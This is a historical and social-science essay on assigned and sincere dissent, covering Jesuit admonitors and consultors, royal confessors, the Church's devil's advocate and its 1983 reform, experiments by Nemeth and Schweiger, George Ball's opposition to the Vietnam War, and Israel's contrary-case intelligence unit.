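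An admonitor's warnings are private, so there is little evidence of how many generals received one or how they responded. The assistants left more of a record. Friedrich (2009), in *Governance in the Society of Jesus, 1540-1773*, found that they had considerable influence and several times attacked the general's powers. Minutes of their meetings with the general record arguments as well as cooperation.

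One of the clashes Friedrich mentions was between the general Claudio Acquaviva and Paul Hoffaeus, the assistant for Germany and apparently also Acquaviva's admonitor. Hoffaeus lost his position in Rome in 1591 and returned to Germany, where he continued to hold responsible posts. His election had not protected him from removal, but he fared better than most dismissed ministers.

### Consultors who wrote over their superior's head

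Provincials and local superiors have admonitors too. According to Gramatowski's *Jesuit Glossary*, a guide to the order's Roman archive, an admonitor could pass on complaints and delicate requests from other members of the community. A man who was afraid of his superior could therefore go through someone whose job was to tell the superior unwelcome things.

Each superior also has several consultors. He must listen to them on important matters, but the decision remains his.

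| Adviser | Patron | Who chooses the adviser | Who else hears from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admonitor | Superior general | General congregation | Nobody, as a rule |
| Assistants | Superior general | General congregation | A new congregation, in grave cases |
| Consultors of a province | Provincial | Superior general | Superior general |
| Consultors of a house | Local superior | Provincial | Provincial and superior general |

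The patron does not make the regular appointment himself in any of these cases. A rector, the head of a college, could still make a consultor's daily life unpleasant, but he had not appointed him and could not stop him from writing to Rome.

The Society of Jesus's rules for its universities required the consultors to report on the rector once a year to the general and twice a year to the provincial. They sealed their letters so that none of them knew what the others had written. At least every three years, all the teachers and other members had to give their opinion of everyone, including the rector. Ignatius wanted this to be routine so that it would not seem like something new. When everyone has to write, sending a letter is not in itself an accusation, as it would be if only people with a grievance wrote.

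Keeping the letters separate also made it harder to hide a fault. Suppose a rector is neglecting his college, and each of four consultors has a 70 per cent chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four keep quiet is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so Rome hears of the problem roughly three times in four. If they agree to follow whatever the senior consultor does, Rome hears of it only 30 per cent of the time. (A rector who bullied all four of them would have much the same effect.)

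Friedrich found that the general's office compared letters from consultors, rectors and provincials, noted where they differed and used the differences to direct local superiors. If it had too little information, it put off the decision and reprimanded the official responsible. Gramatowski describes how clerks in Rome copied extracts from consultors' letters and sent them to provincials, often with instructions that applied only if the reports were true. This condition gave the local superior some protection against malicious reports. He could probably guess who had complained, though, because each house had only a few consultors.

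The letters also went to the general, who had the power to act on them. Millar Carvacho (1999), in *El gobierno de los jesuítas en la provincia peruana 1630-1650*, shows that the general governed the Peruvian province directly by correspondence and took part in choosing its superiors, and that the province settled nothing important without consulting Rome. But a consultor in Lima who criticised his rector might have to live with him for more than a year before an answer came.

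Historians have shown more clearly how Rome used the letters than how frank they were. Rome exploited differences between the reports, so consultors did not always repeat what their superior said. Friedrich also warns that most Jesuit correspondence was dutiful administrative writing about money, people and local conditions. One Jesuit said it was a donkey's job to compile the annual reports, which were a more public kind of letter. The Irish Jesuit Archives hold a file of consultors' letters from eleven men in Sydney and Melbourne to their provincial in Ireland. The file includes a summary of the points they raised, so somebody read at least these letters.

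Juan de Mariana, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote a long critique of the order's government in about 1605, thought the reports were too frank. He complained that, judging by the files in Rome, hardly any Jesuit who lived far from Rome was honest. Mariana was an angry witness, and criticizing colleagues takes less courage than criticizing a rector. Still, his complaint about secret accusations suggests that the letters contained more than praise.

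Mariana's treatment shows that the system stopped working when the criticism was of the general's own rule. He wanted regular general congregations and less control from Rome. His critique appeared in print in 1625, after his death, and the next year Vitelleschi ordered Jesuits to burn their copies or hand them in. A consultor could safely tell the general about a bad rector, because the general wanted to know. But the consultor's future depended on the general, so he had much less reason to criticize the general himself.

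Ignatius had designed a more independent adviser, the collateral. *Part VIII* of the Society of Jesus' Constitutions describes him as a companion for a superior who was inexperienced or needed help. The collateral did not owe the superior obedience and had to tell him about his mistakes even when not asked. If the superior disagreed, the collateral was to give way unless he saw very clearly that the superior was wrong. Gramatowski notes that the order rarely used collaterals after Ignatius. Perhaps few superiors liked having a companion they could not command.

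### Confessors to kings

Jesuits also advised patrons outside the order. In the 1550s King John III of Portugal asked for a Jesuit confessor. The man he wanted was reluctant, but Ignatius told him to accept. Many other Catholic rulers followed John's example. A confessor saw the king regularly and in private, and could refuse him absolution, the forgiveness of his sins. If the king believed his salvation was at stake, ignoring the confessor was much riskier than ignoring a jester.

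Robert Bireley, a Jesuit and historian, studied Jesuit royal confessors in *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* (2003). In 1602 Acquaviva instructed royal confessors to keep out of politics, but he also expected a prince to listen patiently to whatever his confessor felt bound in conscience to say, including reports of misconduct by royal officials. These instructions were hard to reconcile because an unjust war or a crushing tax could be a matter of conscience. The king, unlike a Jesuit rector, had never promised to obey either instruction.

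William Lamormaini, confessor to Emperor Ferdinand II, encouraged him to issue the Edict of Restitution in 1629, which ordered Protestants to give back church lands they had taken since 1552. Ferdinand welcomed the advice because he wanted the lands back too. In 1635 he was ready to suspend the edict to make peace with the Protestant princes, and Lamormaini objected strongly. Ferdinand consulted a group of theologians, many of whom were more accommodating, and made peace anyway. Lamormaini's advice might have prolonged the war, but he suffered no reprisal for speaking frankly and remained confessor until Ferdinand died in 1637.

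Nicolas Caussin lasted less than a year as confessor to Louis XIII of France. In December 1637 he told the king that the war was ruining his subjects, that his alliances with Protestants were wrong, and that he should be reconciled with his exiled mother. All of this was an attack on Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister. Louis seems to have been shaken, but within days he dismissed Caussin and banished him to Brittany.

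A Jesuit consultor who had a criticism of his rector had a duty to report it in a sealed letter to someone with authority over the rector. Caussin, as the king's confessor, could rely only on Louis's willingness to listen, and Richelieu could talk to Louis too. Caussin's successor was Jacques Sirmond, a learned Jesuit of seventy-eight who gave Richelieu much less trouble.

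## Assigning someone to argue the other side: the devil's advocate in canonisation

A Jesuit admonitor was obliged to speak only if, after praying about it, he thought the general was at fault. The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, better known as the devil's advocate, had to argue against making people saints whatever he privately thought. This is *assigned dissent*, which someone voices because it is his job, as opposed to *sincere dissent*, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

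### What the pope had to decide

A cause of canonisation is the process by which the Church investigates a dead person and decides whether to declare them a saint. It normally has two stages. The first, beatification, gives the candidate the title "blessed" and allows Catholics in a particular place or religious order to venerate them. The second, canonisation, makes the candidate a saint for the whole Church. A martyr's supporters have to show that the candidate died for their faith. Other candidates, known as confessors, need evidence of "heroic virtue", meaning goodness far beyond the ordinary, and of miracles that followed prayers to them after their death.

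Nearly everyone who takes part in a cause for canonisation wants it to succeed. The Church will not consider a candidate without a widespread reputation for holiness, so a cause starts with many admirers. A saint could bring pilgrims to a town and prestige to a religious order, and an order could keep a cause going for generations. McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, found that at least 80 per cent of the male confessors beatified between 1588 and 1900 had belonged to a religious order. No opponent stands to lose anything if the candidate is canonised. A pope who listened only to the people who came forward would therefore hear one side of the case, and he could not easily reverse a canonisation.

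Local people could venerate someone unfit to be a saint. In 1171 Pope Alexander III wrote to the king of Sweden about a monk who had been running a monastery while the abbot was away. The monk got drunk after dinner and tried to stab two of his fellow monks, who clubbed him to death. Some of the local people then honoured him as a martyr. Alexander told them to stop, and said that even if the man worked miracles they could not venerate him as a saint without Rome's authority. In 1234 Gregory IX put an extract from this letter into church law, reserving canonisation to the pope.

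### From prosecutor to promoter of the faith

*The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015) traces the office of devil's advocate back to the criminal courts. Under Roman law, a trial needed an accuser. From 381, if an accuser could not prove his charge, the Church gave him the penalty he had sought for the accused. False accusations fell sharply, but honest people also became afraid to report serious crimes.

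Around 1200 Pope Innocent III let judges open an inquiry themselves when respectable people were talking about an offence. More crimes came to trial, but the judge now looked like the accuser as well. Church courts therefore gave the job of accusing to a separate official, the *promotor fiscalis*. These officials appear in French records from about 1274 and were common in the fourteenth century. In 1344 a church council at Noyon complained about their excessive accusations and made them swear to act only when they had just cause and were certain of guilt.

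Inquiries into proposed saints borrowed the courts' methods, including sworn witnesses and written questions. A postulator represented the people who wanted the canonisation. For a long time nobody had the job of opposing him, so the cardinals and papal judges who studied a case had to think of the objections themselves. At the Council of Basel in 1436, a bishop asked to hear from the "procurator of the faith" before the council finished discussing Peter of Luxemburg. Popes mentioned a promoter of the faith in individual cases in 1519 and 1525.

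Pope Sixtus V founded the Congregation of Rites, the body of cardinals that took over canonisation causes, in 1588. Popular accounts usually say he also created the devil's advocate in 1587 or 1588, and Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024) credits him too, but his decree does not mention a promoter. Over the next few decades, the pope's *promotor fiscalis* opposed individual causes. In 1630 Pope Urban VIII ordered the promoter to put his objections in writing, which made it harder for him to offer only token ones. Gray dates the first permanent promoter of the faith, Antonio Cerri, to 1631.

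The promoter did not have to invent objections. When the cause of Charles Borromeo, the reforming archbishop of Milan, came up in 1610, the *promotor fiscalis* announced that he had nothing to say against it. Borromeo may have been an unusually strong candidate, but he was also unusually popular. His case shows that appointing someone to argue against a candidate does not guarantee that they will.

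### Prospero Lambertini

Until 1708, the same man usually prosecuted criminals and argued against candidates for sainthood. That year Clement XI gave the two jobs to different people, and Prospero Lambertini became assistant promoter of the faith. Lambertini held the senior post from 1712 to 1728, then wrote the standard work on canonisation, which guided the Congregation of Rites for almost two centuries. He became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740.

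As promoter, Lambertini had to find fault with the cause of Joseph of Cupertino, a seventeenth-century friar who, according to many witnesses, floated into the air while he prayed. Lambertini later wrote that the witnesses to these flights were of unquestionable integrity, and in 1753, as pope, he beatified Joseph. Anyone who had tried to infer his real opinion from his objections might have got it wrong.

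The promoter was expected to object in every cause, so the pope learned little from the fact that he objected. He could learn more from how well the candidate's supporters replied. The expectation also made objecting less offensive, as with the Jesuits' compulsory letters.

As pope, Benedict used the same idea in marriage cases. He had heard that church judges were annulling marriages too easily. In Poland some people had married three or even four times in church while their earlier spouses were still alive. A husband and wife who both wanted to be free had no reason to contradict each other, so the judge might hear no argument for the marriage. In 1741 Benedict created the defender of the bond, an official who had to argue in every case that the marriage was valid. Like the promoter, the defender was there because everyone with an interest in the outcome might want the same thing.

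### How the argument worked

The Code of Canon Law of 1917 set out the procedure in 143 canons, most of them based on older rules. A cause began in a diocese, where the bishop appointed judges, a notary and a local promoter of the faith. The postulator submitted a list of statements he hoped to prove, with the names of his witnesses. The promoter wrote the questions, which had to be factual and could not suggest the answer. The judges kept the questions sealed between sessions, and the postulator could not attend the hearings.

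The promoter could also call his own witnesses. He was supposed to start with people who had known the candidate well, including any the postulator had left out. A session was invalid if he missed it and nobody had summoned him. He and the judges swore to do their duty, keep the proceedings secret and accept no gifts. Anyone who broke the oath faced an excommunication that only the pope could lift.

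These powers over the evidence probably mattered as much as the right to object. An opponent who sees only what the supporters collected can point out gaps, but he cannot know what a former servant or an angry cousin would have said.

When the diocese sent its papers to Rome, the local promoter wrote separately to the Promoter General there about whether the witnesses seemed trustworthy and whether the judges had followed the rules. An advocate then wrote the case for the candidate. One of the Promoter General's deputies checked the advocate's summary of the evidence against the original. The Promoter General wrote his objections, the advocate replied, the cardinals gave their opinion, and the pope decided whether to open the cause formally.

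If he did, a second inquiry followed under papal authority. It examined what the candidate had actually done, whereas the first had mostly examined whether people thought him holy. The Promoter General supplied the questions and appointed two deputies in the diocese, at least one of whom had to be present. Once Rome had accepted the inquiry as valid, three meetings were held to discuss the candidate's virtues or martyrdom.

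| Meeting | Who took part | What the promoter and advocate contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Ante-preparatory | The cardinal in charge of the cause, officials and expert advisers | Objections to the case, and replies |
| Preparatory | The cardinals of the Congregation, officials and advisers | New or sharper objections, and replies |
| General | The pope, with the cardinals, officials and advisers | Any further objections, and replies |

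The promoter argued at all three meetings but did not judge. The rules required both sides to be brief and clear. After each meeting, the promoter could drop objections that the advocate had answered well and press those the advocate had dodged. The pope made the final decision. Miracles were examined separately, and more had to occur after beatification before the candidate could become a saint.

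Gray quotes José Noval, a commentator on the Code, who thought a promoter could honestly admit that a candidate's virtues were well proved. Noval still wanted the promoter to raise small difficulties, because these often turn out to be serious.

Gray gives a good reason for separating the people who argue from the people who judge. Someone who has to do both tends to form an early opinion and then discount whatever does not fit it. With an advocate on each side, the judge can compare two arguments he did not have to make himself. This claim about how people think is testable, and psychologists have since run experiments on assigned dissent.

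The promoter also had an advantage over the official critics in China, whose memorials an emperor could shelve. The promoter's objections went into the same file as the case for the candidate, and the candidate's advocate answered them before the cardinals and advisers met. The pope could still overrule the promoter, but it was much harder for him to avoid reading the objections.

The promoter's job was also safer than a Chinese critic's because he was usually contradicting the petitioners rather than the pope. His objections might infuriate a bishop or a religious order, but the pope had appointed him to make them and might have no strong feelings about the candidate. Lambertini argued against candidates for twenty years and later became pope. A promoter who opposed a candidate the pope badly wanted to canonise would have been in a more awkward position.

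### The case against Joan of Arc

A church court under English control had Joan of Arc burned for heresy at Rouen in 1431. Another court annulled the verdict in 1456. In 1869 Félix Dupanloup asked the pope to make her a saint. He was the bishop of Orléans, which she had saved from an English siege. Many French Catholics came to want her as a national heroine of their own, especially once they were at odds with a secular republic. Leo XIII formally opened the cause in 1894, under a procedure much like the one later set out in the 1917 Code.

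Several promoters in turn argued against her, and they drew heavily on evidence from her own trial. She had attacked Paris on 8 September 1429, the feast of the Virgin Mary's birth. While a prisoner at Beaurevoir, she had jumped from a high tower although, by her own account, the heavenly voices that guided her had told her not to. This looked like disobedience and possibly attempted suicide. The most damaging objection was that, six days before her death and with the executioner waiting, she had signed a paper renouncing her voices. This was understandable in a frightened girl of about nineteen, but hard to call heroic.

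Her supporters could find answers in the same records. Joan had told her judges that she jumped because she feared for the people of Compiègne, which was under siege, and because she would rather die than fall into English hands. She said she had later confessed and asked God's forgiveness. She also took back her renunciation within four days, though she had good reason to think she would be killed for it. The attack on Paris was harder to defend, because when her judges asked whether it had been right to fight on a feast day, she told them to move on.

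The last of the three meetings on her virtues took place in November 1903, and Pius X declared them heroic the following January. He beatified her in 1909. Benedict XV canonised her in 1920, while the Vatican and France were repairing diplomatic relations.

The promoters gave unwelcome advice and came to no harm. They did not stop Joan's canonisation, but they made it impossible for her supporters to claim that she had never wavered. It is hard to tell how often such objections changed a decision, because a weak cause could stall for a century without any public refusal. Most of the candidates the promoters successfully opposed are therefore unknown today.

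### The reform of 1983

By the twentieth century, the procedure had begun to look old-fashioned because it relied mainly on questioning witnesses, which was of little use when the candidate had died centuries earlier. In 1930 Pius XI set up a historical section in the Congregation of Rites to study causes with no living witnesses. In 1969 Paul VI replaced the two inquiries with one, run by the local bishop with Rome's permission. The Promoter General no longer had deputies in the dioceses, although he still wrote the questions.

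John Paul II went much further in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* in January 1983. He cited advances in historical scholarship and bishops' frequent requests for a simpler but still thorough process. He also wanted to involve bishops more closely, in line with the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s. Bishops would now run the local inquiries in their own right. In Rome, an official called a relator would study each cause. Working with an outside collaborator, the relator would also prepare the file on the candidate's virtues or martyrdom by the standards of critical history.

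The promoter of the faith kept his post and gained a second title, prelate theologian. John Paul gave him the job of chairing the meeting of theologians who assess each cause, voting in it and writing the report. He also attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert, without a vote. Promoters used to argue against the cause in front of the judges, but the decree does not require him to oppose it.

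The relator is supposed to put the awkward evidence in the file, and a good historian will. He may also find things in an archive that a lawyer with a list of objections would miss. But he has to both build the case and look for its weaknesses, which is what worried Gray. Gray welcomes the historical methods but thinks the Church would still do well to have two sides argue.

Alberto Royo Mejía, a Spanish canon lawyer who was promoter in 2024, said in the Catholic World Report interview that the popular name had gone but "the idea is the same". He compared himself to a prosecutor whose special task is to look for the truth. He said that affection or carelessness can lead supporters to present a candidate badly or leave out research, and that every saint has defects. The article describes his role as writing down all the possible arguments against a canonisation.

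His account is compatible with the decree if he objects out of habit or conviction, since the decree does not forbid objecting. But a successor who found objecting unpleasant could do much less of it and still fulfil every duty on the list.

The Church can also hear from people who object sincerely, rather than because they were assigned to. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about Mother Teresa, gave evidence in her cause in 2001. As an outside witness, however, he lacked the powers a promoter had under the old rules to see the whole file, call other witnesses and answer her supporters' replies. John Paul had let her cause start three years early, and he beatified her in 2003. Pope Francis canonised her in 2016.

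John Paul's own cause is a harder test, because his successor Benedict XVI had worked closely with him for more than two decades. Benedict waived the whole waiting period and beatified him in 2011, six years after his death. Francis canonised him in 2014. In 2020 a Vatican report described how John Paul had made Theodore McCarrick archbishop of Washington despite a warning about allegations of sexual misconduct. An official opponent might not have found that warning in time, but he would have had a reason to look for it. It might also have come out without him if the wait had been longer.

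### Did the reform cause the rise in saints?

The rate of beatifications rose more than seventeenfold at about the time the promoter lost his duty to object. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, counted 285 non-martyrs beatified from 1590 to 1982, or 0.73 a year, and 345 from 1983 to 2009, or 12.8 a year. The timing alone does not prove that the change in the promoter's role caused the increase.

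The timing is less neat if we separate John Paul's years before the reform from those of his predecessors. Barro and McCleary count 319 of these beatifications under John Paul and 52 under Benedict by the end of 2009, or 371 in total. Only 345 date from 1983 or later, so John Paul must have carried out the other 26 before his reform.

| Period | Non-martyrs beatified | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
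| 1590 until John Paul's election in October 1978 | 259 | 0.67 |
| John Paul, before the reform | 26 | About 6 |
| 1983 to 2009 | 345 | 12.8 |

So the rate was already about nine times its historical average while the old promoter was still at work, and it then roughly doubled. Some of the later increase may also have had little to do with the new rules. John Paul beatified people an average of 109 years after their deaths, and many of the causes he finished in the 1980s must have begun long before he became pope.

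Several other things changed too. Before 1983, a confessor (a candidate who was not a martyr) needed at least two miracles for beatification and two more for canonisation. Now he needs one for each. This must have helped many candidates, since a cause with strong evidence of virtue could wait decades for a second convincing cure.

The reform also cut the minimum wait after death from fifty years to five, but this seems to explain little of the rise in beatifications. Barro and McCleary found that 16 per cent of beatifications after 1983 took place within fifty years of death, compared with 13 per cent before, when popes sometimes ignored the rule. Without these cases, beatifications still rise from 0.63 a year to 10.8.

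John Paul also plainly wanted more saints, and from more countries. He often beatified people on his travels. Barro and McCleary think the Church was partly responding to competition from Protestant churches, particularly evangelical ones. They find that John Paul and Benedict named far more people than their predecessors, even after allowing for religious competition and the stock of earlier saints. They suspect that standards for beatification fell, but the Church may also have had more good candidates or assessed similar ones faster.

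Royo suggests why the process might have sped up. Before there were relators, he says, the promoter had to study every cause himself, and causes got stuck as if in a narrow funnel. If so, the old promoter may have kept the numbers down largely because he had too many causes to study. The reform could then have produced many more saints even if his objections had rarely defeated a cause.

McCleary and Barro's newer figures run to early 2022 and include martyrs. Beatifications of confessors averaged 0.7 a year up to 1977, then 12 under John Paul, 12 under Benedict and 10 under Francis. (McCleary and Barro also revised John Paul's total slightly, to 312.) Three quite different popes kept much the same pace, which makes John Paul's personal enthusiasm a less complete explanation. The steady pace fits a lasting change in the rules or the staff, although his successors also inherited a queue of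 causes from him.

Beatifications of martyrs averaged 5 a year up to 1977, then 40 under John Paul, 97 under Benedict and 165 under Francis. Martyrs do not need a miracle to be beatified, so the lower requirement for miracles can hardly explain the rise. Much of it comes from the Spanish Civil War. Paul VI had blocked those causes until fifty years after the deaths. Most of the deaths were in 1936, and the first beatifications followed in 1987. This part of the rise could easily be mistaken for an effect of the reform, because the delay happened to end in the 1980s. Even without the Spanish martyrs, John Paul's rate was about 21 a year.

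To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many causes reached Rome each year and what happened to them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 causes a year used to reach the cardinals and 5 succeeded, while 100 now reach them and 50 succeed. There are ten times as many new saints, but a candidate's chances have not changed. If 45 of those 50 successful candidates would have failed under the old procedure, however, the loss of an opponent becomes a much more likely explanation. The number of beatifications is the same in both situations, so researchers cannot use it alone to distinguish them.

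The old case files contain the promoters' objections, so researchers could see which causes stopped after a serious objection and which were merely waiting for the promoter to read them. They could also use the change of rules in January 1983. By then, some candidates had already got through the debates on their virtues and lacked only a miracle, while others had not yet faced the promoter. After the change, both groups had the same pope and needed fewer miracles. If the promoter's opposition had been holding candidates back, the second group should have done better at the virtues stage than similar candidates had in the 1970s. Researchers would still have to allow for the effect of the relators, who arrived with the new rules.

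## Tests of assigned dissent in experiments and modern governments

When a promoter of the faith objected to a candidate for sainthood, everyone who heard him knew that objecting was his job. Psychologists have tested whether that knowledge matters by giving people the same objections and changing only whether the objector was playing a role.

### The same words from two kinds of dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran two such experiments with her colleagues. She describes the first in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Participants chose from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and their first choices were all below $150,000.

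The messages each participant saw from the other three were preprogrammed. Two of the three always agreed with her. The third also agreed, argued for a large sum because she believed in it, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth concludes that this second group were convincing themselves they had been right.

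People may discount a devil's advocate because they can't tell what she thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. She appeared to be either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Afterwards participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any version of the devil's advocate. Knowing the advocate's real view made no difference on any measure.

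One reason to discount an assigned critic is that, like the promoter of the faith, he objects every time. Suppose that 80 of a minister's 100 plans are sound, and that a sincere adviser objects to 16 of the sound plans and 12 of the 20 unsound ones. When he objects, the chance that the plan is sound falls from 80 per cent to 57 per cent (16 in 28). An assigned critic objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 80 per cent when he objects.

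This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in one version everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part, since they cannot hope to change her mind, and that a role-player shows none of the courage of a real dissenter. A role also gives listeners a comfortable explanation for the disagreement. They can rebut the objection, feel that they have heard the other side and become surer than before. (An AI model that has been told to argue the opposite case may well have the same trouble.)

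### Why other experiments were more encouraging

Researchers in business schools had already found that assigned opposition could help. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to solve a business strategy case. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. Devil's advocacy groups split in two. One half wrote a plan and stated its assumptions, the other half attacked it, and the first half revised it until both halves could accept it. Dialectical inquiry groups also split in two, but the second half wrote a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated.

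Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and work together again. A patron who judged the methods by how his advisers felt afterwards would therefore have chosen consensus, which produced the worst recommendations.

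Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed fast-rising middle managers over time. Structured conflict again led to better decisions, and with practice the groups became quicker and liked their methods more. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using structured conflict produced significantly better plans than their members did, on average, alone.

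Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments also found devil's advocacy more effective than an expert's unopposed recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe the result as showing that individuals made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate, so it may not apply to a group such as a council. Many of the early experiments used an artificial task in which people learn to predict a number from several clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called findings from such tasks equivocal and noted that the order in which people received the material might affect the results.

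Researchers also disagree about which method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to finish their plans.

The larger conflict, between Nemeth and the business researchers, arises partly because they compared different things. Schweiger found that assigned dissent could beat consensus. Nemeth's second experiment compared dissenters with one another, so it provides little evidence on whether a devil's advocate is better than nobody, and both could be right. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy reduced a group's tendency to seek information supporting its existing view, but that genuine disagreement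 reduced it more. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found the same ranking among 201 employees and managers, and its results suggest that genuine disagreement worked partly by making groups less confident.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that people produced on their own after the discussion, while Schweiger's team rated the group's final plan. The difference in the critics' power was probably more important. Nemeth's accomplice had to follow a script to keep the arguments identical, but this meant that nobody had to satisfy her. In Schweiger's groups, the plan could not go forward until the critics accepted it.

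A devil's advocate can also help by getting people to share what they know. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, describes an experiment he ran with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, in which groups had to solve a murder mystery. The mystery had a right answer, and the members of each group held the evidence for it between them. Everyone knew some of the clues, but others were known to only one member, and groups often fail to discuss clues that only one person knows. Groups with one member assigned to question assumptions did much better.

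Assigned dissent may work best when someone already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. The tendency to keep backing a losing choice fell when group members began with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure made it easier for a doubter to keep talking.

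More recent work does not suggest that disagreement helps teams in general. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disputes in hospitals, reports only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and team performance. The benefits are clearer in teams high in an organisation, when disagreement stays separate from personal conflict and researchers measure the quality of a particular decision. A cabinet fits these conditions fairly well, though its members may not keep disagreement separate from personal conflict.

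A 2026 pilot study, *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, used a planted juror who opposed the other five only if they had all agreed. This avoids adding opposition to a group that already has some. But the method depends on the others believing the planted juror is sincere, and a minister could hardly keep up that deception with the same colleagues for years.

### George Ball and the president's favourite doubters

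George Ball, the second-ranking official at the US State Department for much of the 1960s, opposed the war in Vietnam. In November 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending troops would put 300,000 men there within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. By the end of 1966 the United States had more than 380,000 troops in Vietnam.

Under Lyndon Johnson, Ball wrote long memoranda against escalation in Vietnam. In July 1965 Johnson let him argue his case to the other senior advisers, and a week later announced that he was raising the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000.

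*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) explains how the government absorbed such objections. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966, had doubts of his own. He writes that once Ball began to express doubts, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing. Thomson calls this the domestication of dissenters. He admits that it had worked on him too, since he felt dignified and accepted when his superior called him his "favorite dove".

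He also describes an "effectiveness" trap, where officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for a later one that might never come. Resigning would have ended what influence they had. In the invented calculation used earlier for an adviser's choice, losing influence counts against speaking even if the patron never punishes anybody.

Ball believed his own arguments. In his memoirs he complained that Johnson had called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided. He said the label had protected him, but he resented later writers who took his campaign for a stylised exercise. His position was close to that of Nemeth's accomplice whose real views everybody knew, because his colleagues could still treat his sincere arguments as part of the procedure.

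The label is too simple an explanation for Ball's failure. The New York Review of Books notes that under Kennedy, opponents of intervention such as Ball never had enough support to form a faction. Reinstein (2018) argues that both Kennedy and Johnson used intelligence to confirm their existing views and filtered out analyses suggesting the United States could not win. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* traces Johnson's decisions to his passion for his domestic programme. If he thought losing Vietnam would wreck that programme, a better argument about the war might not have moved him, whoever made it. Thomson himself allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

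Ball gave unwelcome advice for years without being punished. He left in the autumn of 1966, and Johnson later made him ambassador to the United Nations. But he did badly on the remaining test, which was influence.

### Israel's contrary-case unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence directorate had been convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. Afterwards the directorate set up a small unit to argue against the directorate's assessments. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

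Popular accounts often turn this into a "tenth man" rule, under which one person must disagree if nine agree. That version owes much to the novel and film *World War Z*. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the real unit in 2007 as a staff of experienced officers who criticised its reports and wrote papers on unlikely dangers. They could send their papers directly to the head of intelligence and the main decision-makers. This avoided the problem Li Linfu had created for the Tang critics, because no superior could stop a paper on its way up.

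The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Twice in late September he wrote to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

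A warning that Hamas might start a confrontation is less useful than one that gives a date or describes the plan. Still, his warning was far from the only one. Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, had each issued two documents warning of war, and that another was due on 8 October. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that junior analysts and border sentries had repeatedly raised the alarm and that their superiors ignored them.

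Sincere dissenters failed here as well as assigned ones, so it is hard to blame the unit's role for what happened, though the role may have made things worse. Four warnings in three weeks suggest that the unit's head was seriously worried, but a reader used to contrary papers from that office could easily have missed that these were different.

Leaders' reactions to the warnings also had little to do with how intelligence officers argued. A patron who suspects his advisers' motives can dismiss sincere warnings as easily as assigned ones. Ynetnews' *‘War warning’ dismissed* accuses Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of ignoring repeated alerts while he pressed on with his overhaul of the courts, including an explicit warning of war from the head of the Shin Bet three months before the attack. Avraham (2026), in *האזהרות שלא פורסמו* ("The Warnings That Were Not Published"), describes postponed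 meetings and Netanyahu's suspicion of what his security chiefs told him.

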